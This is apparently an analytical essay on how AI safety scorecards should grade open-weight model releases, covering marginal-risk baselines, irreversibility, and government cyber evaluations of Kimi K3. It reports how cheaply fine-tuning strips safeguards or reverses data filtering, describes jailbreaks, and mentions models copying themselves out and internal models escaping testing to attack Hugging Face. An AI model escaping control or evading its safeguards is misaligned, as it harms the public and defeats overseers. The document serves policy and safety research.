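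This approach leaves out the companies for which the question matters most. Mistral and Z.ai promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks but had not done so by the time of SaferAI's assessment, and DeepSeek had never promised one. As a result, none of the three companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index that published their flagship's weights has a SaferAI score. Someone who saw only the percentages might think that Cohere had the worst framework, when these three had none to assess.

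None of the 65 criteria mentions open weights, and the paper gives no reason for how it treats them. How open weights affect a developer's score depends mostly on two groups of criteria. One covers containment measures, which stop people from stealing the weights and stop a model from copying itself out. The other covers deployment measures, which stop users from misusing the model. In both groups, 60% of the score depends on whether the company has "precisely defined" its measures for every level of risk in its framework, and 40% on whether it has shown that the measures are good enough. If the company scores higher for strong outside verification, that score is used instead.

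SaferAI doesn't give developers a zero for containment just because they release open weights. A strict grader could, since it makes no sense to guard weights that anyone can download. The clearest evidence of SaferAI's approach is its entry for G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates.

### How G42 scored with a plan that allows open weights

G42's framework has four security levels. Level 1 is for models with minimal hazardous capabilities, and G42 lists its specific measures as "None. G42 may choose to open-source models." At Level 2, G42 must make it highly unlikely that criminals, terrorists or other malicious groups could obtain the weights. A model needs Level 2 security before it reaches G42's capability threshold for biological threats or offensive cybersecurity. If G42 cannot provide that security, it must pause work on the model's capabilities.

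The framework's measures against misuse fit this division well. Level 1 includes a model card, a way for users to report harmful behavior, and security training for staff, all of which G42 can provide for a model that people download. Level 2 adds filtering requests live, reviewing stored conversations later, and rolling out the model in phases, all of which G42 can do only on a service it controls.

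Stelling and colleagues scored these plans as follows.

| Criterion | Containment | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Measures precisely defined at every level | 50% | 50% |
| Proof that the measures are sufficient | 10% | 0% |
| Outside verification | 10% | 25% |
| Result for the group | 34% | 30% |

The containment result is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10, and the deployment result is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0. Outside verification made no difference because its score was lower than the result in both cases. SaferAI explained that G42 had been vague about some measures and had not yet defined any for Level 4. In the containment entry, SaferAI quoted the line about open-sourcing but did not criticize it.

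G42 scored 34% for containment, above Google DeepMind's 25%, and 30% for deployment, behind only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also had the highest score of any company (90%) on a separate criterion about what containment has to achieve at each level of risk. In practice, SaferAI gave credit for the kind of readiness that Stein-Perlman had proposed to reward.

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses in a footnote. Another company with the same release policy might have scored lower, particularly if it had described its levels in terms less close to SaferAI's criteria. The published explanations at least let readers check the individual scores.

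A harsher reading would not have changed much anyway. Containment and deployment measures each make up about 4.4% of the overall score, and the criteria for what those measures must achieve add about 1.7% each. If SaferAI had given G42 zero on all of them, G42's overall score would have fallen from 24% to about 20%, moving it from third place to roughly level with Google DeepMind.

The bigger weakness is that SaferAI gives companies credit for having a commitment even if the commitment is weak. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could set its thresholds too high to catch dangerous capabilities before deployment and still score well for having defined them. A developer could therefore write a framework like G42's, put nearly all its models in Level 1, and publish their weights. Stein-Perlman's condition that the threshold must not be too high was meant to prevent this. SaferAI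 partly guards against it with a criterion that requires companies to show that their measures keep risk below a stated tolerance, but that criterion makes up only about 3% of the total score. G42 got 25% on it, and no company got more than 50%.

### Meta's low containment score

In version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta wrote that it had been open-sourcing AI research and models for over a decade. SaferAI gave the company 10% for containment measures, more likely because Meta described them in little detail than because of that history. G42 scored 34% even though it explicitly kept the option to open-source, and xAI, whose flagship was closed, scored 0% because it had said almost nothing about its security. Meta did get 75% for describing what containment had to achieve, for example that only a small number of experts could have access to a model in its "Critical" risk category.

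Overall, SaferAI put Meta at 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind at 21% and Meta at 5%. SaferAI's one-point difference means little, since the tables in Stelling and colleagues' paper differ by up to four points for some companies in some areas. Stelling and colleagues attribute the contrast with AI Lab Watch's 16-point gap to their focus on written commitments. Meta had described its threat scenarios and its monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind had hedged more. Meta's rank therefore depended far more on whether the scorer graded written commitments or a wider range of evidence than on how the scorer treated open weights.

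### Criteria that suit downloadable models badly, and one that suits them well

In its criterion on pausing development, SaferAI also asks companies to describe "processes for de-deployment", meaning how they would withdraw a model. G42 scored 25% on this criterion, and SaferAI listed the missing process among the things to improve. G42 could easily write one for models on its own service but not for downloaded copies, so this wording has the same drawback as the AI Safety Index's question about rolling a model back.

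Other wording could give an open-weight developer too high a score. SaferAI's example of good proof that deployment measures work is a company that shows by experiment how much training would make its model resist 99.9% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. For a downloadable model, the proof should cover fine-tuning as well as prompts. SaferAI also gave Meta partial credit for stress-testing its safeguards, although Meta had committed to this only for "models that are not being considered for external release", which outsiders have the least opportunity to attack.

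The criterion on testing for dangerous capabilities is much better suited to open weights. Under it, companies should try as hard as a real attacker would to bring out what a model can do, and fine-tuning the model for the harmful task is suggested in case attackers obtain the weights. OpenAI scored 90%, and G42 and Meta 50% each. A closed developer needs this test in case someone steals its model, while an open-weight developer needs it to find out what any user could do from the first day. The criterion therefore rewards the test that matters most before an open-weight release, without deducting points for the release.

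SaferAI is less favorable to the argument that a release adds little marginal risk because similar models are already available. Its criteria say that a company should not justify its safeguards by comparison with the risks other companies accept. When Google DeepMind revised its framework to allow such comparisons, SaferAI lowered the company's score for risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues worry that if every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standards will lead the rest to lower theirs. They apply this to closed developers too, but an open-weight developer is likely to lose more points because it has fewer other safeguards to cite. It could lose points for relying on marginal risk even when its release adds very little.

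## Estimating what a release adds to existing risk

To check a developer's claim that a release adds little risk, a rater has to know what people could already do without the release, using search engines, ordinary hacking tools, paid AI services and models that anyone can download. Much of the later work on this question builds on a method that researchers at Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere published in February 2024.

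### Six steps, one threat at a time

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method adapted from threat modeling in computer security. An analyst picks one kind of misuse and works through six steps. The paper includes two worked examples.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
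| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have free tools that find flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already exist, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images |
| 3. Describe the existing defenses | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders scanning their own software | Platforms can take images down, but the software has spread widely |
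| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Vast numbers of images, and models fine-tuned on specific people that non-experts can use |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself | Defenders can use the same models | The models run on a phone, so nobody can contain them, though platforms can act against tailored versions |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
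| Conclusion | Low added risk | Considerable added risk |

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Four, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, contained no evidence of what open models added to the risk. The biological study found that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but such information was already online. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. It just doesn't establish whether open models increase the risk.

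Several of the 25 authors worked for organizations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. That is a reason to read the "low" in the table with some care, although the finding on sexual images went against those organizations' interests.

Kapoor and colleagues say that the method can't settle whether to release a model, because it can't weigh added risk against added benefit, and that it misses threats nobody has thought of. They also leave out scenarios in which AI systems take control from people, which count heavily in some scorecards. The method gives one answer per threat, but a scorecard needs one per developer. If a model adds nothing to six threats and 7 points to a seventh, the average is 1, which looks harmless. A rater who wants to catch dangerous releases should probably base the score on the worst threat, or at least publish the separate answers.

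### How the US government used the idea

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, gave the president a report on whether to restrict open weights. It had asked for public comments and received 332. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

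- It is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

The last condition makes sense for a government considering a ban, since banning a copy of something already public achieves nothing. A rater who grades conduct would still mark down a company that published such a copy without testing it. NTIA itself warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

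NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. In its *Recommendations*, it advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and act once the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. It also wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model catching up. NTIA saw a drawback to waiting for evidence, because researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model is dangerous may arrive after its release.

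Six months later the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by this kind of comparison. The method has held up better than the findings. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. Meta's 2026 "high risk" finding for Muse Spark suggests that this is no longer true. The conclusion that open models added little to hacking went out of date even faster.

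Tse and colleagues found in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

### Kimi K3 against different baselines

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and said it would publish the weights by July 27. In between, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well the model could hack. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is one of the few public comparisons by a government before a major open-weight release.

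The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets toward a working attack on each. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which an attacker must take over in 32 steps. The institutes estimate that the takeover would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws turned into full control | Average steps reached, of 32 |
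|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the best open model before K3 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| Leading US closed models, on average | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, led with the gap between K3 and the US models. K3 trailed them by 44 percentage points and 11.5 steps but set a new high for open weights, about 8 points and 6 steps ahead of GLM-5.2. Its release therefore seemed to add nothing only when K3 was compared with the US models. K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes took this to mean that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody had given it access.

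Both comparisons are correct, but the one with the US models is less relevant to what attackers can do. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards off to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets these models with the safeguards on. Somebody who wants to break into a company may therefore find K3 without safeguards more useful than a stronger model that blocks the attempt or gets them banned. How much more useful depends on how well the US models' safeguards work, which the institutes did not measure.

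Another baseline is K3 itself on Moonshot's own service. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, so an attacker could perhaps have done much the same through the service as with a downloaded copy. Kapoor and colleagues recommend this comparison so that nobody assumes a closed release is safe. But if a scorecard used only this comparison, an open release would appear to add less risk when the company guarded its own service poorly. A rater can avoid this by comparing the release with a reasonably well-guarded service instead of the developer's own.

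These results show that the release raised what downloadable models can do, but they don't measure risk or show how many more break-ins would follow. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its builders had planted for attackers to find. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited which tests the institutes could run, so K3's overall cyber rating depends on ExploitBench alone. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom license, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*.

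### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI got this figure by matching each open model to a closed model with similar results and counting the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse, falling short of a closed model from seven months earlier that was not among the best of its time.

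AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or long-term planning. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may lag slightly less than the estimate suggests. The figures cover only hacking and don't carry over to other areas such as biology.

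AISI also compared the models' prices. On tasks that both models always solved, the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An open model with no new abilities may still add risk if it lets an attacker make about 45 attempts for the price of one with a closed model.

In July AISI could not say whether open models would match the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. By December it had most of an answer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, whose weights came out in November, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. The gap in months had broadly held, but what anyone could download had become much more dangerous. (Neither model completed AISI's hardest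 network.)

Forecasts of what rivals will release are a poor basis for a safety score, even though they may be accurate. A steady lag lets a developer argue that some open model will reach a given level within months anyway, so publishing one today only brings the harm forward. If a rival would have published an equally capable model two months later, the developer could claim responsibility for only two months of extra exposure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the risks they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A rater can reduce this problem by counting only models that are already public.

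People also disagree about whether bringing the harm forward is serious. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected security incidents to increase faster, but not to change suddenly in kind. His evidence was that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that little had visibly changed in the month after its weights came out. A wave of critical software flaws followed, which people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He also doubted that "fine" was the right word when companies were being forced into an expensive overhaul of how they maintain software.

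Lambert's post shows how hard it is to check an estimate of added risk afterwards. A surge in reported flaws may mean that either attackers or defenders are finding more of them, and both can use the same models. He describes how the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. That ability is new, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. A single month with or without a disaster is weak evidence about whether a particular release caused harm.

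### How small additions become a large one

The most common objection to measuring marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one.

Suppose a rater measures risk in points on an absolute scale, such as expected deaths per year, and marks a developer down only if its release adds more than 3 points to the risk from the best model already open. The first model adds 2 points and passes. The second brings the total to 4 but also passes, because the rater compares it with the first. After ten such releases the total is 20, and no developer has been marked down. A company that had gone from 0 to 20 in one release would have failed badly, though the public would face the same danger.

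If releases are scored only on the risk they add, a single developer could exploit this by reaching a 6-point model through three smaller releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to judge an open-weight release against the developer's previous one. Excluding a developer's own models from its baseline would prevent this, but risk could still rise gradually through releases by ten different companies.

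Percentage limits are worse than absolute ones because they compound. If each release may raise the risk by 10%, ten releases can multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and the permitted increase grows each time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends absolute numbers for a related reason. Heart attacks kill vastly more people than sharks do, so if both death tolls rose by 5%, nearly all the extra deaths would be from heart attacks.

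Developers' own policies allow the baseline for measuring added risk to shift. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews these policies and finds that companies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that when baselines shift, total risk can rise without anyone detecting it.

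One usual reply is to measure every model against a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. The other is to set a cumulative cap and accept small additions until their total reaches it. The table applies both to the ten releases, with a limit of 3 points for the fixed baseline and a cumulative cap of 12.

| Release | Total risk after it | Added by it | Moving baseline | Fixed baseline | Cumulative cap |
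|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2nd | 4 | 2 | Passes | Loses marks | Passes |
| 6th | 12 | 2 | Passes | Loses marks | Passes |
| 7th | 14 | 2 | Passes | Loses marks | Loses marks |
| 10th | 20 | 2 | Passes | Loses marks | Loses marks |
| An exact copy of the 10th | 20 | 0 | Passes | Loses marks | Passes |

The fixed baseline stops the drift, but it also lowers the score of the copy's developer, even though keeping the weights private would not have made anyone safer. As models improve, nearly every serious release will exceed the limit, and the rule will become a flat penalty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, worries instead that fixed standards could hold back a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards, though it accepts that moving standards can lead to "risk creep".

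A fixed baseline also takes a lot of work because someone has to estimate how much harm would occur without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes doing this by breaking an attack into steps and estimating each one from historical rates, incident reports and case studies. At least one specialist then reviews each scenario in full. A small scorecard team could do this for one or two threats, but could hardly do it for every model and every kind of misuse.

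The cumulative cap is fairer to the copy but less fair to the seventh developer, who loses marks for adding the same 2 points as each of the six before. It also rewards whoever publishes first, which a safety score should not encourage, and it requires someone to keep the running total.

A third option is to remove the allowance for small additions. In the example, the drift does harm because the rater deducts nothing for additions under 3 points. If the rater instead deducted marks in proportion to the risk each release added, the ten developers would together lose as many marks as one developer that had jumped straight to 20, and the copy would lose none. But nobody can currently tell an addition of 2 points from an addition of 0, so most small deductions would be guesses. A rater might therefore use a fixed baseline to decide which models are dangerous enough to examine, and the added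 risk to decide how much to deduct for those.

### When a release that seems to add nothing does harm

Drift is a problem even if every estimate is right. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* why the estimates may be too low. Their paper covers developers that reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. They found at least six companies whose policies referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. An open-weight developer uses the same reasoning whenever it points to another open model.

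Williams and colleagues argue that a second dangerous model adds no risk of misuse only if at least three conditions hold: attackers know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more together than either can alone. A famous company's release could also reach people who had never heard of the obscure model it resembles.

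Accidents are different because they increase with the number of users. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a second, equally bad chatbot will harm its own users too, however many the first one has. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about models that escape human control. If one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could double the chance.

Their legal analogy is the hardest case for counting only marginal risk. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. The worker would still have fallen ill if any one mine were removed, so no single owner added to the risk, even though the owners together caused the illness. Some courts hold all of them liable, but a scorecard that deducted points only for added risk would penalize none of them.

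*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the moral objection more bluntly. Its author accepts that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that many people would accept it from someone who is putting everyone's lives at risk. The post also calls the reasoning uncooperative, since companies should be agreeing not to build such systems at all. This is a good argument against letting a developer use marginal risk as an excuse, but it is less convincing as an argument against measuring marginal risk, because a rater who ignores what was already available can't tell the first dangerous open model from the fiftieth. SaferAI's rule against comparisons with competitors addresses the objection but loses that distinction.

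A similar problem arises in deciding how closely to test a model. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. K3 would not have qualified on the July results, although it was the most capable hacking model anyone could download. The best existing open model is a better threshold for a rater's close scrutiny than the best closed one.

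### Who has to prove what

Good estimates of added risk are rare, so the score will often depend on who has to produce one. NTIA put the burden on those who want restrictions, saying that these should require significant evidence of risk. That is reasonable for a government, because a ban stops useful work and is hard to reverse. A lower safety score does much less harm, and the rater can raise it in the next edition. The developer can't recall the weights after release, but it has the model before anyone else and can pay for the tests. It therefore seems fair to ask the developer for the evidence, at least when its model is close to, or better than, the best that is already open.

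The burden of proof matters most when the estimate is imprecise. Say a developer's tests suggest that a release adds 2 points of risk, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 6, and the rater starts deducting marks at 3. If the rater has to prove harm, the developer keeps its marks, because the figure may be 0. If the developer has to prove safety, it loses them, because the figure may be 6. Requiring the developer to prove safety therefore gives it a reason to run better tests, while requiring the rater to prove harm gives it a reason to keep the estimate imprecise.

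A comparison deserves credit only if it names the threat, the baseline and the date, and covers what the model can do once a user has removed its safeguards, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. It should also cover cost, as AISI's prices suggest. A statement that a company has made its model safer is not enough. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. That may well be true, but AISI then found that the model matched Claude Mythos 5. A rater could give Moonshot some credit for trying but should still score the release by what AISI measured.

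Many developers will not have published a comparison. Ignoring this would reward developers for not publishing one, while treating every such model as dangerous would penalize small developers for not testing models that couldn't hurt anyone. It helps to score the missing evidence separately from the risk, as follows.

| What the rater can find | Marks for publishing a comparison | Deduction for added risk |
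|---|---|---|
| A developer's comparison that meets the conditions above | Yes | According to the estimate |
| No comparison, but credible outside tests | No | According to the outside tests |
| Neither, and the model is clearly weaker than existing open models | No | None |
| Neither, and the model is close to the best open model or better | No | Provisional, until someone supplies evidence |

A rater would probably have to rely on general benchmarks to place a model in one of the last two rows, and these can mislead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 could match leading models on standard tests and still be weak at hacking, perhaps because Moonshot trained it on the answers of a closed model that refused to help with attacks. A small model can also score low on general benchmarks and still be dangerous if somebody trains it for one dangerous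 specialty. The provisional deduction should therefore be easy to remove, but low general scores alone should not exempt a model built for biology or hacking.

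## Weighing irreversibility and the loss of safeguards

A developer may underestimate how much risk a release adds, and nobody can recall the weights once the mistake is discovered. People often confuse this objection to open weights with a different one, that users can remove a published model's safeguards.

The objections about irreversibility and the loss of safeguards can each hold without the other. Even if a developer found a way to make safeguards permanent, it couldn't recall a published model that turned out to have a danger those safeguards didn't cover. Users may easily get around a closed model's safeguards, but its developer can still shut the model down. A rater should assess the two objections separately because irreversibility is the same for every open-weight release, while the durability of safeguards depends partly on what the developer did. The AI Safety Index's fine-tuning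 indicator covers only durability.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York AI company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, describes what followed. In June 2023, Thorn and researchers at Stanford reported that offenders were using the model to make sexual abuse images of children. That December, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that a public dataset used to train such models contained hundreds of known abuse images. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, 22 months after publishing it.

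The model kept circulating after its removal from Hugging Face. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that another download site, Civitai, still offered it along with hundreds of models derived from it. People had downloaded it from Hugging Face over 6 million times in the month before the removal. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt's *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that it still had over 3 million downloads a month there a few months later, presumably of copies that others had uploaded. One person or program can download a model many times, so these figures are only a rough guide to use. Still, the withdrawal seems at best to have halved downloads on one site.

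Runway wasn't attempting a full recall. It described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Companies that tried harder to remove models had little more success. Meta sent takedown requests to people hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). After Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, about 5,000 of them reappeared on Hugging Face, according to an investigation cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025).

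LAION, the organization behind the dataset, took it down and eight months later published a version with more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images removed. The new version did not change the models already trained on the old one.

Irreversibility also has a benefit, because nobody can take a downloaded model away from the people who depend on it. The US order that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline applied only to access by foreigners. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for every customer. A business running downloaded weights could have kept using them.

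### How well safeguards survive modification

Refusals that a developer trains into a finished model don't last long once someone tries to remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier attempts to make such training durable and concludes that several hundred steps of fine-tuning (small updates to the weights), or fewer, could consistently undo it. Özcan and colleagues describe evidence that well-meaning users can also accidentally damage a model's safeguards while adapting it, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

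Many people who want an unrestricted model don't need to alter one themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The labels don't show how capable these models are, but their availability suggests that the skill needed to remove safeguards does little to keep people from getting an unrestricted model.

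O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on a full collection of text and others on a filtered version. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, 8–9% of the total. They then tested the models with fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge. The filtered models knew much less about these topics than the unfiltered one and did about as well on other topics.

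The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training on the missing material, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as an ordinary business might do, quickly undid one of those methods but not the filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues report that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, and that none of their defenses withstood the strongest combination of attacks they tried. Filtering also seems to work for specific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. They don't consider 10,000 training steps a large obstacle in itself, and expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training material. Even the harmless substitute they used, a set of questions and documents, was made as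 part of a project that cost over $200,000.

Later work makes the protection look cheaper to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing, if the attacker already had suitable data. Their own experiments were on models that learn patterns in proteins instead of language. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting the properties of such proteins, especially the larger models, and hardly affected the rest of their work. Further training restored nearly all the lost ability for about $80 or less, and most of the relevant data is public. (These tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.)

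Recovery cost more for larger models. The largest model was 4.6 times the size of the second largest, and recovery cost three to six times as much. If cost kept growing roughly in proportion to size, recovery would cost about $8,000 for a model a hundred times larger than the largest one. That might deter a hobbyist but not an organized group. This is a large extrapolation, and a language model might behave differently.

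*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether the missing knowledge explains the *Deep Ignorance* result. Filtering ensures that a model hasn't learned from the excluded documents, but it doesn't determine how fast the model could learn from them later. The paper reports that rearranging an unfiltered model's internal numbers, without changing its answers, made it slower to retrain than a filtered model. This finding applies only to the attacks and budget tested. Still, a developer's description of its filter isn't enough to show how well the protection will last.

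What other people do with a model also matters. Thorn thinks that cleaning Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data would have been essential but would probably have had limited effect, because hobbyists later trained the model on explicit images.

A rater should therefore give credit for safeguards according to how hard they are to remove. The AI Safety Index's question about whether "tamper-resistant controls" are in place invites a yes or a no. A better question would be how much money, data and skill a competent tester needed to restore the dangerous ability. A developer that raised the cost from $10 to $10,000 has done something useful, though not enough to justify releasing a model that could help a well-funded group kill many people.

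### What waiting is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how irreversibility affects a decision. Suppose that a model will be useful for two periods and that releasing its weights brings 10 points of benefit in each. There is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden danger, which would cause 150 points of harm once the weights were public. The developer has three options. It can release the weights now. It can withhold the model for one period while it runs a test that is certain to find any danger. Or it can offer the model as a service and withdraw it after one period if it proves dangerous, which would limit the harm to 30 points.

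| Choice | If the model is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights now | 20 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 5 |
| Wait one period and test | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Offer a service that the developer can withdraw | 20 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 16 |

Waiting beats releasing here because the developer learns whether the model is dangerous before taking a step it can't undo. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the two options are equal when 20 − 150p = 10 − 10p, or p = 1/14 (about 7%). Below that, releasing immediately does better than waiting. The service does best because it is useful from the start and the developer can still correct a mistake. A developer that ran a service for one period, then published the weights if the model proved safe, would also get 16. Z.ai did something similar when it opened access to GLM-5.3 in stages.

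Waiting helps only if somebody tests the model. A developer that waits a period and then publishes without testing gets 10 − 15 = −5, which is worse than releasing at once. Waiting is also no better than releasing at once if the test misses a dangerous model more than about 29% of the time and the full harm then follows. A rater should therefore reward what a developer learns before a release, not the delay itself.

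All this supports caution when the danger is uncertain, but not a penalty when the danger is known to be negligible. At a 1% chance of danger, releasing now yields 18.5, waiting yields 9.9 and offering a service yields 19.6. At zero, releasing and offering a service both yield 20. The weights still couldn't be recalled, but there would be no reason to recall them, so a rater who marked down the release would be penalizing a decision that harmed nobody.

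When DeepSeek published its v3.2 model in December 2025, its documentation mentioned no safety tests. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that skipping the tests would still have been extremely irresponsible. A rater who agrees can deduct marks for the missing tests without deducting any for the release.

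### Failures of closed safeguards

Defenders of open weights can reply that the example overstates how well developers control their closed models and how much harm withholding a model prevents. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Release now | Wait and test | Withdrawable service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Withdrawing the service limits the harm only to 90 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
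| There is a 25% chance that thieves take the weights and spread them | 5 | 5.25 | 13 |
| A rival publishes an equally dangerous model after one period, so the release accounts for only half the harm | 12.5 | 9 | 16 |

Safeguards on closed models do fail. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025), Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch reviewed four companies that had said their latest models might help extremists make biological weapons. He found decent evidence that the filters at OpenAI and especially Anthropic were robust, but Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its filters, and he considered xAI's claims dubious. A closed model can also do harm before its developer offers it to anyone. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping from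 internal testing.

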